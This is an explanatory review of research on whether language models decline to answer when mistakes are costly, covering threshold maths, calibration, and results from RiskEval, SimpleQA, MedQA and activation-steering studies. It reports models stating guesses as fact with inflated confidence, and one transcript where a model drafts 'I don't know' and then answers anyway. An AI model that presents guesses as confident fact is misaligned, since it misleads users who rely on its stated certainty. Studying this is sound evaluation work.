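# Risk-sensitive decisions in language models: whether the capacity exists and how it can be trained

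## What is a risk-sensitive decision, and when should a model decline to answer?

Large language models will answer almost any question, and some of those answers are wrong. A risk-sensitive decision is a choice between answering and declining that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a framework called RiskEval to test a range of models for this behaviour. The models kept answering nearly every question, even under extreme penalties. The researchers concluded that current models lack the "strategic agency" to turn uncertainty into risk-sensitive decisions.

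Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, note that when a model is unsure about a high-stakes medical question, a wrong answer is usually worse than a refusal. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, make a similar case for questions from medical licensing exams, where a model may do better to hand an uncertain decision to a doctor. Abstention here includes both handing over a decision and saying "I don't know". But a model that refuses every medical question is no use to a patient. The same model also gets both trivial and serious questions, so one fixed level of caution can't suit them all. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast inventing the expansion of an acronym with inventing an elevator's capacity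 limit.

### The threshold

The standard way to study the decision is to turn it into a small game. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty. Let q be the true chance that the answer the model would give is right. Then:

expected score of answering = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q − λ(1 − q)

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays when q − λ(1 − q) is above zero. Collecting the terms in q gives (1 + λ)q > λ, or

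q > λ/(1 + λ) = t

The confidence threshold is t. The model should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. At t, the two choices are worth the same. Solving for the penalty gives λ = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants answers only above 90% confidence should set the penalty at 9.

Suppose someone asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the answer it would give has an 80% chance of being right.

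| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score of answering at q = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | answer |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | either |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 | abstain |

The question, the model and the model's knowledge are the same in every row, so the right decision changes only because the penalty for an error changes.

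The top row is ordinary exam marking, in which blank and wrong answers both earn nothing, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models state guesses as fact, because developers choose between models on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

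Some evaluations apply a penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores question-answering products that look up documents before they reply, and uses λ = 4, the break-even row for the drug question. The products receive only the questions, so the result measures their default caution. To test whether a model adjusts to the stakes, an evaluator has to state them or give the model some way to infer them.

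### The same rule in other forms

Papers in this field score the game in several ways, which can look more different than they are. Kalai and colleagues mostly use a version without penalties: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns t. Answering earns q on average, so the model should answer when q > t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, in which a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. This doesn't change which choice is better, because every score is shifted by the same amount and divided by the same positive number. On the drug question with λ = 10, an abstention would earn 0.909 and answering would earn an expected 0.8, so the model should again abstain.

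*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold t and adds another scoring rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score of answering is q − t. An error under this rule never loses more than 1 point, whereas the penalty λ reaches 99 at t = 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

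Wu and colleagues vary both the reward and the penalty, but when abstaining scores 0, only the ratio of the two affects whether a model should answer. A reward of 4 and a penalty of 1 give λ = 0.25 and t = 0.2. Their questions have four options, so even a blind guess has a 0.25 chance of being right. That is above t, so a model should never abstain under this scoring.

All of this holds for a policy that maximises its expected score. A language model's behaviour also depends on the wording of the prompt, so it may respond differently to "errors cost 3 points" and "abstaining earns 75% credit", even though the best policy is the same under both. Kalai and colleagues compared the two wordings on a small scale and found similar performance.

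The rule predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition, the automatic sorting of inputs into classes. Under this rule, a system withholds its label when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case where the penalty is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error. The system should then assign a label only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, the same threshold as λ = 4.

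*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only for a system with the exact probabilities, which no real system has. This is true, but a system can often make the right decision without them. As the 2020 paper points out, if the threshold is 0.8, a system that can tell that a probability exceeds it doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, each penalty has its own threshold. A model that may face either λ = 1 or λ = 10 must be able to tell whether q is above 0.5 and whether it is above 0.909, and the more penalties it may face, the more precise its estimate of q must be.

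### Where an estimate of q comes from

Researchers cannot observe q for a single question, because the answer is either right or wrong, so they use substitutes that they can measure in a model.

Stated confidence, written c, is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct. For example, a model might reply "95%" when asked how sure it is that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Kumaran and colleagues gave models ten verbal classes to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

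Token-probability confidence is the probability a language model assigns to the token that represents an answer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before it produces one. If a multiple-choice question has options 1 to 4 and the model assigns 0.62 to the token "2", its confidence in that option is 0.62, whether or not it states a number.

P(True) falls between the two. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to "true". If the model answered Canberra and assigns 0.9 to "true", P(True) is 0.9. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this measure for open-ended questions, which have no short list of options to compare. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats P(True) as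 a probability of being correct only after adjusting it against questions with known answers.

Confidence measures are usually tested for calibration. A measure is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

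Good calibration is weak evidence that a model makes good decisions. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gets every question wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer. Its calibration error is zero, but under any penalty for wrong answers it loses the maximum on every question.

A less extreme case involves three models that are each right on 60% of questions and are scored at λ = 4. The first reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Since 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.8, its best option is to abstain on every question and score 0. The second reports 95% confidence on half the questions and 25% on the rest, and is right at those rates. It can answer only the confident half and average 0.5 × (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.375 points per question. The third gives the same calibrated reports as the second but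 answers every question, so it averages 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1. Its confidence reports alone would not reveal that it ignores them when deciding whether to answer.

The constant 60% lacks what researchers call discrimination, the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues measure discrimination separately from calibration, because one can change without the other. When they rescale a model's token probabilities so that confidence matches accuracy more closely, calibration improves, but the answers keep the same ranking by confidence, so discrimination doesn't change.

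A poorly calibrated model can lose points even when its decisions are consistent with its stated confidence. If its stated confidence c is 0.95, answering at λ = 4 appears to have an expected score of 0.75 points. If such answers are right only 40% of the time (q = 0.4), the expected score is really −2. Wang and colleagues use c in place of q when they judge whether a decision was optimal, so they measure how well decisions fit the model's stated confidence, while the points it actually earns depend on q.

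### The score of a model that never answers

Two quantities describe how a model uses the option to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. A model that is asked 100 questions, answers 40 and gets 30 of them right has 40% coverage and 75% accuracy on answered questions.

Kalai and colleagues report figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Both quantities can be calculated from these figures. Neither model received a scoring rule in this run.

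| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Average score at λ = 0 | 0.160 | 0.206 |
| Average score at λ = 1 | −0.048 | −0.562 |

With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, but its lead disappears once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points per error. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything, and its share of correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. It answered roughly one in eleven of the previously declined questions correctly, so abstaining on them had been sensible.

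Yet at λ = 1 both models score below zero, the score a program would get by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. This always-abstain baseline requires no knowledge or judgement, so it is a good minimum standard. A model that scores below it would have done better to abstain on every question. The comparison is a little unfair to these two models, which were not told about the penalty. But Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the scoring rule, and all four fell below the baseline at penalties of 3 and 9.

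Moon gives a compact formula for the distance from the baseline. In the version of the game where abstaining earns t,

gain over always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

In the penalty version, the gain is this amount divided by 1 − t. A model therefore beats the baseline exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold, and coverage multiplies the gain or the loss. Because this condition applies to average accuracy, a model can meet it while making poor choices on individual questions. At λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Two answers with q of 0.99 and 0.7 average about 0.85, which is above the threshold, but the answer with q of 0.7 loses half a point in expectation.

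A policy that has the true q and follows the rule can't fall below the baseline in expectation, since each question it answers adds a positive amount on average. A clearly negative score over many questions is therefore a sign that something has failed, but it doesn't identify what. Moon makes this point about a group of small open models that scored below zero. When forced to answer, they were right on only 35–61% of questions, and the negative score alone could not separate not knowing from deciding badly. A positive score can mislead too. A model that is right 95% of the time and never abstains scores 0.75 per question at λ = 4 while ignoring the penalty, so researchers can learn very little about risk-sensitivity from easy questions.

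### Risk-sensitive and risk-averse

In this literature, a model is risk-sensitive if its decision changes when the stakes change. It need not be risk-averse, which in economics means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. The drug question at λ = 4 offers that choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble worth 0 on average. A risk-averse model abstains there, and probably also at q = 0.85, where answering has a slightly positive expected value.

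Risk sensitivity and risk aversion can each occur without the other. A model that declines half of all questions whatever the penalty is risk-averse but insensitive. One that follows the threshold exactly is fully sensitive but not risk-averse, because it considers only the average payoff. A model that answers only above 95% confidence at λ = 4 and 99% at λ = 10 is both sensitive and risk-averse. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate their question, whether a model changes its policy as the payoffs change, from earlier studies of models' risk attitudes and loss aversion.

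An output printed by Wu and colleagues shows how hard it is in practice to tell risk aversion from a failure to calculate expected value. The model had a confidence of 0.95 and faced a penalty of 8, so the threshold for answering was 0.889 and the expected value of answering was 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points. The model wrote that the possible loss of 8 outweighed the possible gain of 1 despite its high confidence. Wu and colleagues present this as a case of a model skipping the expected-value calculation, but it also reads like risk aversion, and a single output can't settle which it was.

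A high abstention rate is weak evidence of risk-sensitivity, because, as Moon observes, an instruction that names the abstaining reply can raise abstention by itself. A risk-sensitive model changes how often it abstains when the threshold changes, and it abstains on the questions it should decline.

### What "strategic agency" consists of

Here, a system has agency to the extent that its choices follow from its own uncertainty and from the stakes. This functional definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious or wants anything. A ten-line program with an accurate table of probabilities could meet it in full.

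Even in this modest sense, the ability has parts that can fail separately, and researchers divide it differently. Wu and colleagues divide it into doing the task, estimating confidence, and reasoning with expected values. Kumaran and colleagues describe two stages, in which a model forms a confidence signal and a policy then compares that signal with a threshold. Moon requires that abstention be an available reply, that the model apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and that it have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. The first of these requirements is a condition on the test. The others require the model to estimate its probability of being correct, compare that estimate with the threshold, and be disposed to act on the result.

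A model needs a usable estimate of q, meaning a signal in its words, token probabilities or internal activity that separates the answers it will get right from those it will get wrong. Researchers can test for this signal without asking the model to make a decision. If the signal is missing, no decision rule can help the model choose which questions to answer, so it can only answer all of them or none.

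The model must also compare its estimate with the stakes. With a penalty of 4, for example, it must work out that answering requires 80% confidence and recognize that 70% is too low. A researcher can test this step alone by putting the probability in the prompt and observing what the model chooses. A failure would weaken the claim that the model reasons about risk, but it would be easy to fix, since software outside the model can do the comparison in a line of code.

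The disposition to act on the result is harder to isolate. A model might have a good estimate, do the arithmetic correctly when asked, and still answer because its training rewarded answering. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, attributing the rigidity they found to behavioural priors that favour always answering. The clearest evidence would be a model that correctly explains why it should abstain and then answers anyway. Without such cases, researchers have to infer that the disposition is missing by ruling out failures of estimation and comparison.

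## Do models answer less often when mistakes cost more?

The most direct test of risk-sensitivity is to ask a model the same questions several times, changing only the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. In two large tests of this kind, models abstained almost equally often whatever the penalty. In a third, four leading models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but the increase was smaller than the penalties warranted.

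### Flat abstention curves

Wang and colleagues ran RiskEval on ten models. Five are commercial models from OpenAI and Google: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other five have open weights: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. The questions came from GSM8K (school math problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions from dozens of fields). The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed sample of 128 questions from each of the other two.

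Each prompt included the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100, and an instruction to give a best answer and a numeric confidence. It didn't include the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the penalty.

On HLE, abstention rates barely changed as λ rose to 100, where an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right. Stated confidence also stayed flat. The paper's abstract treats the flat confidence as a second failure, but its appendix calls it desirable. The appendix is right, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance that an answer is correct.

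Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence c. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model answers when c is at least t and abstains when c is below t. Normalised regret also measures how far off the decisions were, by averaging over all questions a score that is zero if the decision fits the stated confidence and |c − t| if it doesn't. If a model states 70% confidence and answers at λ = 10, where t is 0.909, its normalised regret on that question is 0.209. Multiplying by 1 + λ converts this to points, so the expected loss from answering instead of abstaining is 11 × 0.209 = 2.3 points.

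The table gives some of the results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within ten bands of confidence. Normalised utility is the average score divided by 1 + λ. At these penalties, it is roughly minus the share of questions the model answered wrongly.

| Benchmark | Model | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Normalised utility |
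|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 |
| HLE | GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 |
| HLE | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-mini | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | 0.105 | −0.181 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-nano | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.284 | −0.274 |
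| GSM8K | GPT-5-nano | 0.811 | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.148 | 0.005 |

On HLE, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence on only about a quarter of the questions, and it got more than half of them wrong.

Policy consistency on HLE and GPQA Diamond is high for penalties (λ) up to 5 and drops sharply from 10 onwards. A model that answered every question at every penalty would produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't by itself show the shift into unstable behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe. Answering is consistent only when a model's confidence is above a threshold, which rises from 0.833 at λ = 5 to 0.909 at λ = 10. On HLE, five of the ten models had an average stated confidence between those two values, so if they kept answering everything, their answers would usually stop being consistent at λ = 10.

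Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, and found similarly flat curves. They used GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers and a control with no penalty. Their prompts allowed the model to answer "I don't know" and told it to maximise its expected reward. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, and on MedQA they never abstained in about 70,000 replies (11 models, 1,273 questions and five conditions). Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

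### When answering everything is reasonable

A flat curve is a fault only if the model should have abstained. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should answer every question as long as its accuracy is above t, or equivalently, as long as λ is below accuracy/(1 − accuracy). For a model that is right 97% of the time, that limit is 0.97/0.03, or about 32.

On GSM8K, the models in the 11-model test answered 85–96% of questions correctly, so their break-even penalties ran from about 6 to 24. At penalties of 1 and 5, every model earned more by answering everything than by always abstaining, so only the results at 25 and 100 count strongly against them. The failure is clear at a penalty of 100, where even a model with 96% accuracy loses about 3 points per question by answering everything.

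RiskEval's GSM8K results are even weaker evidence. Nine of the ten models had a positive average score even at penalties of 10 and above. Policy consistency can also be misleading here. GPT-5-nano, in the last row of the table, acted in line with its stated confidence on only 2% of questions. Its answers were right more often than that confidence suggested, so it scored slightly above zero by not acting on it.

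A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones should start abstaining at a lower penalty. Suppose it has a 99.5% chance of being right on nine questions in ten and a 74.5% chance on the tenth, for an average of 97%. At λ = 10 it should decline to answer the tenth, which raises its average score from 0.67 to 0.85. So the ideal abstention rate on an easy benchmark does rise with the penalty, but only a little. With 128 questions per penalty, RiskEval could easily miss a change of two or three percentage points.

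The MedQA result is harder to justify because error rates ran from 6% to 36%. At λ = 25, even the most accurate model lost about half a point per question (0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56). The least accurate model should have started declining some questions once the penalty reached about 2.

### Did the models "know" they were likely to be wrong?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it. Their own calibration figures on HLE make this hard to sustain. At penalties of 10 and above, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Gemma 3n stated an average confidence of 0.875 but got more than 85% of the questions wrong. A model that answers when it reports being nearly certain is acting on its stated confidence, and the problem is that this confidence is wrong.

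Judged by its stated confidence, Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions lost it only 0.025 per question on the normalised scale, but it scored 0.790 below a model that always abstains. Anyone who took its stated confidence at face value would miss most of that loss. GPT-5-nano fits the researchers' description better, because it stated about 50% confidence on average and still answered most questions. This gave it the highest regret of the ten models.

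The GPQA Diamond results support the conclusion better, because several models were fairly well calibrated there. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 0.675, with a calibration error of 0.089, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. It should have abstained on almost every question at penalties of 10 and above, but its decision contradicted its stated confidence on 199 of 200.

Even this evidence is limited, because the prompt asks for the answer first and the confidence second. A model that writes in that order has already decided to answer before it states its confidence. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probability of being right may fit its decisions better than the number it states. If so, the decision could still follow from the internal estimate, and the mismatch would be between that estimate and the stated number.

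A transcript in Mohamadi and colleagues' paper comes closer to showing a model that recognises it should abstain and then answers. On a GSM8K problem about two people's salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the problem didn't give one person's pay rise. It wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know" and drafted that reply in the required format. Then it added "But if forced to choose...", although the prompt didn't force it to, and answered 99,076.92, which the benchmark marked wrong. In a second transcript, with a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned similarly about the possible loss and abstained. The paper doesn't report how common either pattern is, so these cases show only that both can happen.

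Very high penalties also make scores sensitive to faults in the answer key. In the salary example, 99,076.92 is exactly right if both salaries rose by 40%, so the model may have interpreted the question sensibly and been marked wrong because of the key. If 1% of a benchmark's answer key is faulty, a model that gets everything else right scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per question at λ = 100, slightly worse than never answering. A cautious model could allow for such faults, but it can't easily identify the questions that have them.

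### Models that did respond to the stakes

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 abstained more often on GPQA when the penalty was higher, an exception to the same paper's main finding. GPT-4o abstained on 22 of 448 questions (4.9%) when the prompt gave no penalty and on 93 (20.8%) at λ = 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models still abstained far too rarely at λ = 100, because a model should then answer only when it is more than 99% sure, and accuracy on this benchmark ranged from 24% to 74% across the 11 models.

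Kalai and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models respond to the stakes. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the threshold rose.

They also ran the questions without stating any scoring rule. Scoring both sets of replies with the same penalty of 1 shows whether stating the rule helped.

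| | Share correct when told never to abstain | Score at λ = 1, rule not stated | Score at λ = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the rule, and Grok 4 gained the most. It gets about half the questions right, so it would have scored about −0.02 if it had answered them all. It reached 0.22 by declining some. Declining at random would only have moved its score from −0.02 towards zero, so Grok 4 must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong. This requires some usable estimate of its chance of being right.

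The adjustment was still too small to keep the models above the always-abstain baseline of zero at penalties (λ) of 3 and 9. Gemini 3 Pro needed only a modest change at λ = 3. With 71% right and about 29% wrong, answering everything would score about −0.16. It would have reached zero by declining about 5% of all questions, provided they were all ones it got wrong.

The researchers also had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. At λ = 1 this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped all four models at the higher penalties as well. Whether two answers agree helps predict whether they are right, and the models weren't fully using that information when they decided in a single attempt.

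### Why the studies disagree

RiskEval and the SimpleQA study had no models in common, and they used different questions and instructions. Any of these differences could explain why one found flat curves and the other found rising ones.

Whether a penalty makes a model abstain clearly depends partly on how hard the questions are. In the 11-model test, GPT-4o received nearly the same instructions on MedQA and GPQA but abstained only on GPQA, which was harder. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models detect their own uncertainty more easily on hard questions. But abstention stayed flat on HLE, which is harder still, possibly because several models stated high confidence there despite getting most questions wrong. The penalty may have no effect unless the model also registers that a question is hard. That wouldn't explain why GPT-5-nano still answered when it stated about 50% confidence.

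Kalai and colleagues gave the model the threshold, telling it, for example, to abstain if its chance of being correct was below 75%. RiskEval gave only the penalty, so the model had to calculate the threshold itself. RiskEval also asked for a "best answer", which may itself encourage answering. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence changed almost nothing in RiskEval, so a general reminder isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues did a small comparison of wordings, but it doesn't settle whether having to calculate the threshold matters, because the penalty wording they quote in the article also states the threshold.

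Other experiments show that a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer multiple-choice questions only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. With the prompt they had used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they chose the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate at that threshold. Gemma can therefore abstain with the right prompt, but the researchers had to search for that prompt.

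Moon measured how far wording alone can raise abstention, using 500 factual questions and 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of small open models. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but the higher threshold also raised it by no more than 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the same line.

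Moon's results also suggest that the choice of models matters. Moon used the template of Kalai and colleagues, with the threshold stated, and gave four of the small models questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. They scored below the always-abstain baseline at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as the leading models did. But the leading models abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, and none of the small models detectably did. Because the wording was the same and the questions were similar, the most likely explanation is a difference between the models. RiskEval fits this explanation to some extent, because it tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Kalai and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o, an older model, also adapted a little on GPQA. A cleaner test would give the same large and small models both sets of instructions on the same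 questions.

### Benchmarks with one fixed penalty

Far more models have results on benchmarks that use a single penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Its main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as 0, so this is the average score at λ = 1, multiplied by 100. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

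Unlike ordinary accuracy, the index rewards restraint. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. This rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, so they answered about 49% and 39% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy, 36%, but answered only about 31% of all questions wrongly, so it ranked above both on the index.

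These scores reflect each model's default caution, but we can't tell from them whether that caution would change with the stakes. At λ = 1, a model that always answers when it is more than 50% sure, whatever the penalty, would make the same decisions and get the same score as a model with the same knowledge that follows the threshold correctly. At λ = 9, the first model would still answer at 60% confidence, for an expected loss of 3 points, while the second would abstain.

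The benchmark's prompt doesn't give the penalty either. As quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), it tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the model can't calculate a threshold from it.

The newest leading models in the varying-penalty tests described here are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026. Moon's later study, from November 2026, covers only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. AI companies have since released stronger flagship models, which may not show the flat curves or partial response found in these tests.

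## Does a model's own confidence drive its choice to abstain?

When a model abstains equally often at every penalty, the stakes aren't changing its decision, but its confidence might still be, with the threshold fixed in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by measuring both on the same questions. They then altered the confidence inside one model and found that its abstention changed. This is the strongest evidence that language models have at least part of the capacity Wang and colleagues found missing.

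In their account, the model first forms a level of confidence, and a policy then compares it with a threshold. An experimenter can therefore intervene by changing either the confidence or the threshold.

The study has four phases, all based on 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers converted to multiple choice. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Confidence without the option to abstain

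In phase 1 the models had to pick one of four options. GPT-4o chose correctly on 63.7% of questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, and in a separate prompt asked it to state its confidence in that answer.

They took both measurements before mentioning abstention because the option to abstain changes the probabilities. In phase 4, for instance, GPT-4o's token probabilities already reflected the instruction about when to abstain, so they were no longer an independent measure of its confidence.

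The raw token probabilities were much too high. The researchers corrected them by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which they chose using 1,000 other questions so that confidence matched accuracy. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token-probability confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-4o and between 0.63 and 0.70 for the other three models, so it was useful but far from reliable.

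### Free abstention

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." The table shows what each model did. The last column is calculated from the response shares. Its values for Gemma and Qwen are slightly lower than the paper's, which don't match those shares.

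| Model | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% |

A model could abstain for reasons unrelated to its own confidence, such as a question's topic or wording. To test this, the researchers compared several predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions: its token-probability confidence from phase 1, the question's difficulty, a score for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. With all predictors on a common scale, confidence had about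 ten times the effect of any other.

Even so, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. All the predictors together scored 0.139.

Although GPT-4o's confidence was related to its decisions to abstain, abstaining helped it little. It declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 5.4 percentage points higher than when it had to answer everything. Per 100 questions, it gave up about 34 correct answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones. With a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, its average score would be 0.637 − 0.363λ in phase 1 and 0.300 − 0.134λ in phase 2. Abstaining this way scores higher than answering everything only if λ is above about 1.5, and higher than never answering only if λ is below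 about 2.2.

### Changing the confidence inside the model

The link in phase 2 is a correlation, so something else could cause both low confidence and abstention. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used activation steering. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers add another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations as the model runs and observe how its output changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma, whose weights are public.

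To build the vector, they picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Using only correct answers meant that the vector wouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding the result should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

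They tested steering on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the questions to 53.7% when it answered 93%. So steering greatly changed how often Gemma answered but didn't make it much better at choosing which questions to answer.

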